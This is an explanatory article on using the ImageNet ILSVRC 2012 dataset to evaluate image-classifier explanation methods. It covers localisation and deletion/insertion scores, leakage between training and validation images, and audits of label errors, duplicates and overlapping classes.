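# ImageNet (ILSVRC 2012) as a test set for explanation methods, and the risk of testing on training data

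## What ILSVRC 2012 contains and how explanations are scored on it

ILSVRC 2012, also called ImageNet-1k, is a collection of about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Computer-vision researchers assembled it for the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a public contest to write programs that name the object in a photograph. It is still a standard dataset for training and comparing image classifiers. Researchers also use it to compare explanation methods, which are meant to show why a classifier gave an image its label, usually by marking the parts of the image that influenced the decision.

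The same dataset thus serves two purposes, which is a possible source of error. Machine-learning developers normally fit a system on one set of examples and judge it on another, because a system can do well on the examples it was fitted on for reasons that do not carry over to new ones. With explanation methods, this separation can fail in several ways. The classifier may have been trained on the test images, parts of the explanation method may have been fitted on them, or a researcher may have tried several settings on them and kept the best. A *held-out image*, in the strict sense, is one that was used for none of these purposes. Whether published comparisons use held-out images depends on how the organisers divided the dataset and on what the usual scores require.

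### Construction and splits

The parent collection, ImageNet, dates from 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, an English database that groups nouns with the same meaning into entries called synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first version had over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories, when commonly used datasets held tens of thousands of images. The contest organisers, who describe their work in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), selected 1,000 of the categories. Some are at the bottom of the hierarchy and others are higher up, and the organisers intended none to overlap. More than a tenth are dog breeds, so a good part of the classifier's work is telling similar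 animals apart.

To label the images, software first gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and general web search and guessed each one's class from the accompanying text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw each candidate with the definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and answered yes or no to whether the object was in the picture. They did not choose among the 1,000 classes or name other objects. A photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard, a monitor and a printer can therefore carry the single label "computer mouse". This complicates testing explanations, because a classifier may well use the keyboard to predict "mouse". An explanation that marks the keyboard would then describe the classifier correctly even though it marks an object other than the labelled one.

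The ImageNet organisers list the following counts, which did not change between 2012 and 2015.

| Split | Images | Images per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

The organisers collected the validation and test images separately from the training images. According to the ImageNet announcement of the 2012 contest, they gathered 150,000 new photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people label them, and released a random 50,000 with their labels as validation data. They also promised to remove any duplicates of training images, although Kisel and colleagues still found some. The new photographs are up to three years newer than the training images. A comparison of explanations on training and validation images therefore involves two groups that differ in when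 and how they were collected, as well as in whether the classifier learned from them.

Many of the images also have bounding boxes, upright rectangles that annotators drew tightly around each instance of the labelled object. Every validation and test image has them because one task in the contest required programs to locate the object as well as name it. Only part of the training set has them, and this alone makes the validation images more convenient for testing whether an explanation falls on the object.

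The more important reason is that the test labels are secret. ImageNet scores results on the test images only through its own server and allows at most two submissions a week. This suits a contest between classifiers but is of little use to someone who wants to run thousands of altered copies of an image through a network and look up a box for each one. Researchers therefore use the validation images as their test set, as Kisel and colleagues note for classification in general. The name "validation" is a little misleading here, because validation data are ordinarily used to choose settings, and the public validation images can still be used that way too.

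Explanation researchers seldom train their own classifiers. They download a finished network from a public library, and the usual networks in these libraries, such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, were trained on the ILSVRC 2012 training images. A classifier may still depend on ImageNet when the test images come from elsewhere. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, tested attention maps on PASCAL VOC07 and MS COCO, but they started from public networks pre-trained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer, so the weights below that layer still came from ImageNet.

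### Kinds of explanation

The commonest explanation of an image classification is an *attribution map*, which gives every pixel or region of one image a score for its importance to one prediction. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define an attribution method as a function $E$ that takes a model $m$, an image $x$ with $d$ input values and a class $c$, and returns a list of $d$ numbers:

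$$E(m, x, c) = e \in \mathbb{R}^d .$$

An explanation method takes the model as one of its inputs. Two classifiers can give the same photograph the same label based on different evidence, and their maps should then differ. The class is also an input, since the evidence for "dog" and for "sofa" usually lies in different parts of the photograph.

Three methods recur throughout the literature. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and sums them into a coarse heat map. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the class score over small steps from a blank or blurred starting image $x'$ to the real image $x$, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the classifier's average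 output when that pixel is visible.

RISE deserves a closer look, because its inventors also devised the most widely used version of the tests described below. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, write $f$ for the classifier's confidence in the class, $I$ for the image and $M$ for a random mask that keeps some pixels and turns the others black. The importance of the pixel $\lambda$ is then

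$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right],$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The conditional expectation looks as though it would call for a separate experiment for each pixel, but it does not. Given that the pixel is visible, the probability of a mask $m$ is $m(\lambda)\,P(M=m)$ divided by the probability that the pixel is visible at all. The sum over masks therefore becomes a weighted average of the masks themselves, and one sample of $N$ masks serves for the whole picture:

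$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{w_1 M_1(\lambda) + \dots + w_N M_N(\lambda)}{p\,N},$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the classifier's confidence when it sees the image through the $i$-th mask, and $p$ is the share of the image that a mask leaves visible on average.

Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a grid of 7 by 7 cells to keep the number of possible masks manageable, then enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The smooth enlargement produces half-dark pixels, which introduces a small theoretical inaccuracy. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that interpreting a pixel's score as the "average output when the pixel is visible" is exact only for masks that are fully on or off.

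All three of these methods work on one image at a time and have no parameters of their own to fit. A *learned explainer*, by contrast, is a second network trained to produce attribution maps for the first. A *concept explanation* describes a prediction, or a part of the network, in terms of an idea that people can name, such as stripes or wheels. A researcher usually specifies the concept with a set of example pictures. An *explanation by example* explains a label by showing other images, such as the training images most similar to the one at hand.

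### Scores that use the annotators' boxes

No one knows the true importance of each pixel in a real photograph, so every score has to rely on a substitute. One family of scores checks an attribution map against the object that annotators marked. These are *localisation scores*, and the simplest is the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues. The researcher tells the method which class to look for and finds the highest point of the map. If that point lies on an object of the class it counts as a hit, otherwise as a miss. For each class,

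$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final figure is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object, so that methods with very coarse maps would not lose out through lack of resolution.

They also tested a "method" that always points at the centre of the image, a comparison that many later evaluations lack. On VOC07 it scored 69.5%. The best real method, on the GoogleNet network, scored 85.1%, while layer-wise relevance propagation, on a smaller network, scored 68.1%, slightly less than the centre point. On COCO, whose pictures are more crowded, the centre point scored only 27.7%. A pointing-game score of 70% is therefore barely above the centre point's score on VOC07 but far above it on COCO. A map that ignores the classifier altogether is a *trivial comparison map*, and its score is a baseline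 for judging the others. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, used three such maps: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a smooth bump in the middle of the image.

The other common localisation score asks for the extent of the object. The researcher keeps the pixels of the map above some threshold, draws the tightest box $B$ around them, and compares it with the annotators' box $G$ by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

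$$\text{IoU}(B, G) = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap G)}{\text{area}(B \cup G)} .$$

Identical boxes give 1 and separate boxes give 0. A box half the size of the true one, and wholly inside it, gives 0.5. The usual pass mark of 0.5 goes back to the contest, where a program could offer five guesses, each with a label $l_j$ and a box $b_j$. For an image with true label $g$ and annotated boxes $z_1, \dots, z_M$, the error was

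$$e = \min_{j}\, \min_{m}\, \max\{\, d(l_j, g),\; h(b_j, z_m) \,\},$$

where $d$ is 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one, and $h$ is 0 if the boxes overlap by more than half and 1 otherwise. At least one guess had to get both right. When researchers test explanations they normally supply the correct class themselves, so that only the comparison of boxes remains.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the roughly 50,000 ILSVRC 2012 validation images. They set the threshold at a multiple of the map's average value, choosing the multiple for each method on separate images. They tested two versions of their own method, both of which pass a probability down through the network from the chosen class, layer by layer, along the positive connections. The second version also subtracts the map for "everything except this class". In the pointing game, the version with subtraction was the best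 of all the methods they compared. In the box test it failed on 57.0% of images, while the plain version failed on 38.7%. Subtraction leaves only the most distinctive part of the object, perhaps the face of an animal, which helps in the pointing game but makes it hard to draw a box around the whole body. A claim that a method "localises well" could therefore refer to either kind of result.

Petsiuk and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both scores. Suppose a classifier recognises cars largely by the road beneath them. An accurate map would mark the road, and a localisation score would count this as a failure. Such scores measure agreement with people about where the object is, but an explanation should have *faithfulness*, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computes. The two coincide only if the model relies on the object, which can't be assumed when each training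 picture came with one label and a background that often appears with that label.

### Deletion and insertion

The alternative is to leave the annotators out and experiment on the classifier. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, then removing the top-ranked ones should quickly ruin the prediction. In the *deletion* test the researcher removes pixels in order of importance and records the probability of the class after each step. A low curve is good. In the *insertion* test the researcher starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, and here a high curve is good. Write $x_{(k)}$ for the image without its $k$ most important pixels, $x^{(k)}$ for the image with only those $k$ pixels present, and $f_c$ for the output for class $c$. In the averaged form of Gevaert and colleagues, with $L$ steps,

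$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c\big(x_{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

Petsiuk and colleagues use the same idea but compute the area under the curve of the probability against the fraction of pixels removed from the unaltered image or restored to a fully blurred one.

In an invented example, a photograph has four equal regions: a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. One attribution map ranks the regions in that order, and a second ranks them in reverse. The researcher blacks out one region at a time.

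| Share removed | First map (head, body, grass, sky) | Second map (sky, grass, body, head) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One quarter | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One half | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Three quarters | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 |

To get the area, one joins the points with straight lines and adds up the areas of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the mean of its two ends. For the first map the means are 0.65, 0.25, 0.075 and 0.025, which sum to 1.00, so the deletion score is 0.25. The second map scores about 0.66, so the first map, with the lower score, is the better account of this classifier. With the averaged formula, which leaves out the intact picture, the same two maps score about 0.14 and 0.55. The maps rank in the same order under both formulas, but their scores differ, so deletion scores from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers share their code.

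The table also gives the insertion score of the first map. Restoring head, body, grass and sky, in that order, to a black canvas produces the values in the second column from bottom to top (0.00, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90), and the area is again about 0.66. In general, the insertion score of a ranking equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking, as long as removed pixels have the same colour in both tests. The deletion score depends mostly on whether the map identifies a few regions that are necessary for the classification, and the insertion score on whether it identifies a few that are sufficient.

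The deletion and insertion tests use different *fill values*, meaning whatever replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They avoid a plain canvas for insertion because pixels added to it form a shape with sharp edges, which can itself affect the classifier's answer. An oval patch, for example, may lead it to answer "balloon". Blur avoids these edges. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They add that a blurred canvas gives higher insertion scores for all methods. These reasons don't establish that one fill value is correct, and RISE builds its maps by blackening parts of the image, which is also how the deletion test removes them.

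Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these results with ResNet-50 on the ILSVRC 2012 validation images. LIME, in the third row, divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides some of them at random, and fits a simple linear formula to the classifier's outputs. The sliding window hides one square at a time.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
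| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

Both tests rank the methods in the same order here, but they do not always. In the ImageNet comparison in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE again had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the layers of the network. On deletion, DeepLIFT scored much better than RISE, with 0.014 against 0.044.

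*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers an explanation for reversals of this kind. Its method, like RISE, masks the image on a grid, which can be made finer or coarser. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Sharp maps do better on deletion because they pick out the few pixels whose removal does the most damage, while broad, smooth maps do better on insertion because they restore connected pieces of the object that the classifier can recognise. If this is right, the two tests partly measure how sharp or smooth a map is, which has little to do with whether it is correct.

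The same paper argues that deletion is the better test because it starts from the real photograph and tests the classifier near it, whereas insertion starts from a black image unlike anything in the training set. This seems correct for the first steps of the curve. But a complete deletion curve ends at that same black image, and about half of its steps test images that have lost more than half their pixels. Gevaert and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping once 15% of the pixels are missing. This keeps the altered images closer to real ones, but the test no longer measures how the map ranks the remaining 85%.

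### Which images published evaluations use

The evaluations described here mostly score explanations on the validation split, so they avoid the most obvious problem, which is testing on images the classifier learned from. Petsiuk and colleagues computed deletion and insertion on this split, and Zhang and colleagues used all of it for their box test. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) replaced the square cells of RISE with irregular polygons and compared the two versions on the same split, using insertion, deletion and a pointing game based on the boxes. Stassin and colleagues describe using the ILSVRC 2012 validation set as common practice.

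Many evaluations use only a sample of the 50,000 validation images. Using all of them takes a lot of computation with a method like RISE, which needs thousands of passes through the network to explain each image, and scoring adds more. Stassin and colleagues drew 2,000 ImageNet images at random, following an earlier paper, and the grid comparison in *Making Sense of Dependence* used 1,000 validation images. With 1,000 classes, those samples average only one or two images per class, and the result can depend on which images a researcher draws or discards.

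Testing explanations on the classifier's training images is therefore rarer than the worry suggests, although a handful of papers cannot show that nobody does it. The convention of scoring on validation images is clear, and it is sound as far as the classifier's weights are concerned, but it does less to protect the explanation method's settings. An image used to tune an explanation method is no longer held out for that method, even if the classifier was never trained on it. *Making Sense of Dependence* searched for a good grid size on validation images, the same set that the field uses for published scores. Zhang and colleagues were more careful and chose the network layer and box threshold for each method on separate images.

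The deletion and insertion tests need neither the true label nor a bounding box, because Petsiuk and colleagues explain whichever class has the highest predicted probability. Researchers could therefore run both tests on the 100,000 official test images, which ImageNet distributes without labels, and leave the validation images for tuning. This would be stricter than what most researchers do.

Training images do enter in other ways, for example when the explainer is itself a trained model. The natural choice of data for training it is the large labelled set used to train the classifier. The explainer's final score may come from validation images and be valid in that respect, but its training covered only the classifier's behaviour on images the classifier had already learned.

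Training images are also used in research on the inside of networks. To find out what a single unit responds to, a researcher runs a large set of images, called a *probe dataset*, through the trained classifier and looks at the ones that activate the unit most. The ILSVRC 2012 training images are an obvious candidate because there are so many of them. Concept explanations can use them similarly, both as examples of a concept such as "striped" and as random images for contrast. Explanations by example often consist of training images because they aim to show which of those images influenced a prediction, so using them there is deliberate and justified. For units and concepts, researchers choose training images mostly for convenience, and the activations they interpret then come from images that helped to set the weights.

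## What audits of the images and labels have found

Errors in the validation images and their labels can distort the scores of explanation methods tested on them. Several groups have checked the labels since 2020, and they agree that mistakes are common but often disagree about individual images. When Kisel and colleagues merged the earlier checks, they found that more than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but the studies agreed on the label for only 33% of the full validation set. The original label was right for nearly 94% of the images they agreed on, so the studies mostly agreed on the easy images. Any error rate for ILSVRC 2012 therefore depends a good deal on who checked the labels and how they interpreted the class definitions.

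### Wrong labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set with the help of existing classifiers. They chose six networks whose combined suggestions included 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to a trial sample. They kept the original label where all six networks agreed with it, which settled about half the images. For each of the other 24,889 images, five paid raters judged whether each candidate label was present, seeing up to eight labels at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the remaining 3,163 with no acceptable label. When the original labels were scored against the new ones as if they were a classifier's answers, 90.02% were correct.

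Many wrong labels passed the original check because workers were asked only whether one proposed label fit the image. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked annotators the same yes-or-no question about other labels for the same images. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators approved some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one. Workers in the original check would therefore often have approved a picture that the search engine had returned for a similar but wrong class.

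Non-experts are least reliable on animals, and Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth rater for animal classes. Kisel and colleagues instead asked a wildlife expert to relabel the 200 validation images in four classes of the weasel family.

| Class | Correct labels | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | 30% too unclear to identify |
| Weasel | 44% | 16% polecats, 10% domestic ferrets |
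| Polecat | 32% | 40% domestic ferrets |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | 80% domestic ferrets |

The 2% in the last row represents one photograph. The class names partly explain the errors, because "weasel" in American English can mean any of these animals, and "ferret" alone usually means the domestic one.

Errors of this kind affect the interpretation of explanation maps more than their scores. The annotators' box still surrounds the animal, so a map that marks the animal scores well on localisation even if the species label is wrong. Deletion and insertion scores are also unaffected if the researcher explains the predicted class. However, the training images of these classes have many wrong labels too, so a classifier's "black-footed ferret" output probably detects domestic ferrets. Ferrets often appear in homes or with people, as Kisel and colleagues point out, so a faithful map might mark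 a hand or a sofa. A reader who trusted the class name would expect an endangered wild animal and might blame the explanation method.

Wrong labels also matter when people use explanations to find out why a classifier failed. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on 20,000 validation images. Other experts had already given about a fifth of these images more than one permitted label. The panel still struck out 298 of the mistakes (44%) because the prediction was right or arguable or the original label was wrong. An attribution map for one of those 298 images would have explained an error that may not have happened. The panel attributed 13.8% of the remaining 378 mistakes to spurious correlations. In one, the classifier answered "desktop computer" for a picture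 with a mouse, a desk and a monitor but no computer. Explanations are most useful for mistakes of this kind, and a faithful map here would presumably mark the surrounding equipment.

### Classes that overlap

Some labels can't be called right or wrong because two classes have the same meaning. ILSVRC 2012 has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer". WordNet defines the first as a portable computer small enough for one's lap and the second as a small, compact portable computer. Tsipras and colleagues report that the original annotators saw overlapping Wikipedia links for the two. None of the networks in their study did much better than chance at telling such ambiguous pairs apart.

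Kisel and colleagues examined the same pair with OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned web images that classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. It classified 35.8% of the training images labelled "laptop" as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". They also listed 151 classes, in 48 groups, that are near-synonyms, special cases or parts of one another, or that usually appear together. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation images was 73.47% for these classes and 86.59% for the rest.

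Overlapping classes distort deletion scores because a classifier's probabilities sum to one. Suppose a network shown a portable computer gives "laptop" 0.48 and "notebook" 0.47. The deletion curve for "laptop" then starts at 0.48, whereas it would start near 0.95 if the classes didn't overlap. An equally good map therefore gets about half the area, and a smaller area counts as a better result on this test. The curve can even rise. If hiding the keyboard lowers the logit for "notebook" more than the logit for "laptop", some probability moves to "laptop", although the keyboard was evidence for both.

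Methods that contrast one class with all the others should do even worse. Zhang and colleagues' version with subtraction removes whatever supports "everything except this class", and almost everything that supports "laptop" also supports "notebook". The remaining map may be faint or arbitrary even though the classifier has recognised the object. A researcher could avoid most of this by explaining the sum of the two probabilities. Kisel and colleagues suggest the equivalent for accuracy, either merging the classes or not penalising swaps between them.

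### Images that show several classes

Earlier studies reviewed by Kisel and colleagues found that between 15% and 21% of the validation images contain objects from more than one of the 1,000 classes. The higher figure comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who took ten random validation images per class, 10,000 in all. They collected candidate labels from ten networks and asked annotators to choose one label for each distinct object and to identify the main object. They found 2,156 images with several objects. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

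On those 650 images, the networks gave the ImageNet label far more often than a random choice among the objects would, even though nothing about the scene tells a person which object the label refers to. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet that usually appears with a more prominent military uniform. They suspect the networks have learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform", so a picture showing both is best labelled "pickelhaube".

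Beyer and colleagues measured the same effect class by class. They calculated the accuracy of an imaginary guesser that knows every object in the picture and picks one of the valid labels at random. For "desktop computer", where more than three quarters of the images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the guesser would be right 29.9% of the time. Two strong networks were right 71.1% of the time. The networks must have used some regularity in how ImageNet's labels came about, but we can't tell what it was from accuracy alone.

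If the network answers "pickelhaube" partly because of the uniform, an attribution map might show this, but a localisation score would rank that map below a less faithful one that marks only the helmet. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar example with a car and the road. The problem is greatest for classes where the network's evidence is hardest to guess.

When an image contains several classes, researchers must also choose whether to explain the labelled class or the predicted class, which may be different objects. On a crowded desk, for example, the label may be "mouse" while the model predicts "monitor". If the map explains the monitor but is scored against the box for the mouse, even a perfect method will fail. A smaller distortion occurs when one class is part of another, as with "car wheel" and "sports car". A map that peaks on the wheel counts as a hit for either label, but one that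 peaks on the bonnet counts only for the car. Methods that produce small, sharp maps may therefore score higher or lower depending on whether an image is labelled with the part or the whole.

### Differences between training and validation images

Some classes differ in content between the training and validation sets because the organisers collected the two sets at different times. The training images labelled "canoe" mostly show canoes, but many show kayaks or other boats. Kisel and colleagues found that all the validation images in this class show kayaks. OpenCLIP classified 48% of these validation images correctly when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when they renamed it "kayak".

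In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The 50 images show at most 17 different planetaria, so they are not 50 separate observations, and the average attribution score for the class largely reflects one building. That building also appears many times in the training set, among a wider range of planetaria, so a network may recognise it even where no validation photograph matches a training photograph.

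These shifts matter most for comparisons of seen with unseen images. If maps for "canoe" look different on the two splits, the cause may be the network's familiarity with the training images, or it may be a different mix of canoes and kayaks, since people sit differently in a kayak and use a longer paddle with two blades. Comparing the splits alone cannot separate the two causes. Kisel and colleagues describe canoe and planetarium as examples and did not count how many of the 1,000 classes have shifted, so the effect on an average over all classes is unknown.

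### Copies with conflicting labels

Kisel and colleagues found that 797 validation images have a pixel-identical copy in the training set, confirming a count by Vasudevan and colleagues. In every case the copy has a different label. The organisers probably removed duplicates only within each class, which left copies with different labels in place. The training set contains thousands of duplicates among its own images for the same reason, and the validation set has 29 pairs.

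Leakage of test images into training normally raises a classifier's score, because the network was trained on those images with the right labels. These images, however, had training labels that the test counts as wrong. A network that has memorized its training images will therefore misclassify them, and removing them should raise its accuracy. Kisel and colleagues tried this with OpenCLIP and with EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

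| Network | All validation images | Without the 797 copies | On the 797 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.56% | 86.51% | about 27% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.61% | 85.27% | about 44% |

OpenCLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, and its 44% is close to what one would expect if the two labels fitted the picture about equally well. EfficientNetV2, which did learn from them, does 17 points worse. This gap fits the idea that EfficientNetV2 has retained the training labels, but it is only a rough indication because the networks differ in other respects too.

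Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used the neural network CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers, and treated two images as identical when the similarity of their lists was at least 0.98. They found 789 validation images with a match in the training set. ResNet-50 classified 80.37% of the full validation set correctly, but only 29.18% of the 778 images whose match had a different label. It classified all of the other 11, whose match had the same label, correctly. Those 11 do not necessarily contradict Kisel and colleagues' finding that the labels of matching images always differ, because a similarity threshold can also admit slightly altered copies, which a comparison of pixels excludes.

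When an image appears in both the training and validation sets with different labels, it is hard to say what an explanation map "for the true class" means. For example, a photograph of a monitor on a desk might be labeled "monitor" in the training set and "desk" in the validation set. After training, the network might give "monitor" a probability of 0.90 and "desk" a probability of 0.04.

If the researcher explains "desk" because it is the validation label, the deletion curve starts at 0.04. If the curve stays near or below that value, the area under it is at most about 0.04, better than the average of 0.108 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for RISE. A map of random numbers could achieve this. A map that ranks the monitor first may do worse than a random one, because hiding the monitor removes the evidence for "monitor" and lets the probability of "desk" rise. In the insertion test, nearly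 every map scores badly because the model gives "desk" a probability of only 0.04 even on the complete image. Both scores are therefore weak evidence of the map's quality.

If the researcher explains the predicted class, "monitor", deletion and insertion work normally, but the localisation test compares a map of the monitor with a box around the desk. The prediction may also depend on the network's memory of this one photograph, a possibility that researchers study with memorisation values. Both labels correctly describe the picture, so there is no good reason to treat only one as "the true class". The simplest solution is to leave out the 797 images, which make up 1.6% of the validation set.

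Leaving in the 797 validation images that are copies of training images is unlikely to overturn a comparison of methods. They make up 1.6% of the validation set, so they can change an average score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.016, and only if every copy's score moves from one extreme to the other. That limit is slightly larger than the 0.014 gap between RISE and LIME on deletion, but any real effect should be far smaller. A researcher who keeps only correctly classified images will discard most of the copies anyway. Studies that treat validation images as unseen have a stronger reason to remove the copies, because they also appear in the training set.

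Kisel and colleagues searched for near-duplicates, which they took to include cropped, resized or recoloured versions of the same picture and photographs of one object from slightly different angles. They found 269 validation images that match 400 training images, mostly with the same label. Removing the 269 images raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy only from 85.56% to 85.59%, although ordinary leakage like this should inflate accuracy. The change implies that the model was right on about 80% of the removed images, slightly below its average.

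Ramos and colleagues found a larger effect using a looser definition of near-duplicate, which also included photographs of the same person or object in different poses. ResNet-50 was right on 96.06% of the 812 validation images that had an identical or near-identical match with the same label. They attribute this to memorisation, which may be correct, but these images could also be easier than average because they show common subjects clearly. Comparing them with a random sample of other images does not control for that. The near-duplicates are few enough that a cautious researcher testing explanation methods would drop them along with the exact copies.

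### Overlap with web-scale training sets

Researchers know which images a network such as ResNet-50 learned from, but many other networks are trained on web images that may accidentally include copies of ILSVRC 2012 photographs. Ramos and colleagues searched for such copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train one version of OpenCLIP. They found identical copies of 271 validation images, and identical or near-identical copies of 2,281 (4.6%).

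OpenCLIP was right on 60.15% of the 271 identical images and 67.65% of the larger, more loosely matched group, compared with 54.18% of the full validation set. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network benefited from having seen the leaked images. The overlap is well established, but their figures leave doubt about its effect on accuracy. If memory of the pictures were the cause, the exact copies should show at least as large a gain as the looser matches, but their gain is less than half as large. With so few exact copies, that gain is also only about twice the standard error. The gains may instead arise because subjects that appear on the web in many similar versions are easy to recognise.

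OpenAI did not publish the original CLIP's training images, so outsiders cannot search them for duplicates of test images. OpenAI ran its own duplicate detector and, according to Ramos and colleagues, found overlaps of up to 21.5% with some test sets. It found none with synthetic datasets or with datasets created after it had collected the training data. Developers of such networks have usually concluded that overlap had little effect on their results. Ramos and colleagues argue for independent checks because people later use the networks for purposes the developers did not consider.

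Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels. If a validation image was in such a network's training data, the network could have learned the image's details but not its ImageNet label. In a classifier built on top of that network, most layers would have been trained on the image, but the last layer would not. Under the strict definition, the image is not held out, but none of these audits examined whether it behaves like a training image in a test of explanations. Ramos and colleagues considered DINOv2, a well-known self-supervised network, only as a tool for finding copies and did not search its training data.

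Researchers who compare explanations of ResNet-50 and CLIP on the validation images are comparing networks with different exposure to those images. ResNet-50 was trained on about 1.6% of them with conflicting labels, and CLIP was trained on an unknown share with captions. If the training data are public, researchers can search them and remove the matches. Otherwise, the safest test images are ones taken after the developers collected their data.

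### The state of reannotation in 2026

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent correction, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Trained annotators relabelled all 31,250 validation images of 625 classes, naming every object that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. The 625 classes include the dog breeds but exclude most wild animals, which were judged too difficult for non-experts. To help annotators remember the class list, the annotation tool showed a network's 20 most likely labels for each image.

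The annotators gave several labels to 37.9% of the images and no label to 4.3%. For 9.5%, including some with several labels, they found at least one valid label, but none of the valid labels they found was the original. The share with several labels is far above the earlier estimates of 15% to 21%. The choice of classes explains part of this, since pictures of wild animals usually show little else. But even if the remaining 375 classes had no such images, the share for the whole validation set would be 23.7%. The list of 20 suggestions probably led annotators to notice background objects, such as mountains, that earlier studies had overlooked.

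The new labels change how the classifiers compare. EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 learned from ImageNet's labels, while SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images, much as CLIP did. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 are language models that also accept images. The last column covers the 1,894 images that annotators gave a single label that contradicts the original.

| Network | Original labels | New labels | Contradicted labels only |
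|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 26.82% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.28% | 86.53% | 28.56% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.14% | 87.12% | 33.90% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 38.28% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.31% | 72.57% | 39.02% |

On all 31,250 images, SigLIP 2 overtakes EfficientNetV2, and EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. On the contradicted labels, the five networks rank in reverse order. Part of the overall gain comes from the scoring rule, which accepts any answer for images without a valid label and so helps networks that used to get those images wrong.

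The reversal is also uncertain because the new labels contain errors. In a second round, annotators saw the old label, the new label and two networks' predictions without knowing which was which. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the new label on about half of those 1,894 images, and the annotators rejected the new label entirely in 50.6% of these cases. The evidence is stronger for the weasel family, where the labels are the expert's. On 159 of those images, SigLIP 2 rose from 67.92% to 91.82%, overtaking EVA-02, which rose only from 73.58% to 80.50%. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels seem to have learned some of the errors in them.

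For tests of explanations, it may matter more that the new labels change which images count as correctly classified by EVA-02, even though its accuracy hardly changes. It is right under both sets of labels on only 84.37% of the images. A researcher who scores maps only on correctly classified images would therefore lose nearly 6% of the images by switching to the new labels and gain about as many others.

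As of the 2026 paper, these labels were not yet public. *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, the project page of the same group (Visual Recognition Group, CTU Prague), lists a relabelling of the full validation set as in preparation. The labels described so far are lists of class names, which researchers could use to exclude doubtful images or accept several classes as correct. A localisation test would still need new boxes for the objects that the original annotators ignored.

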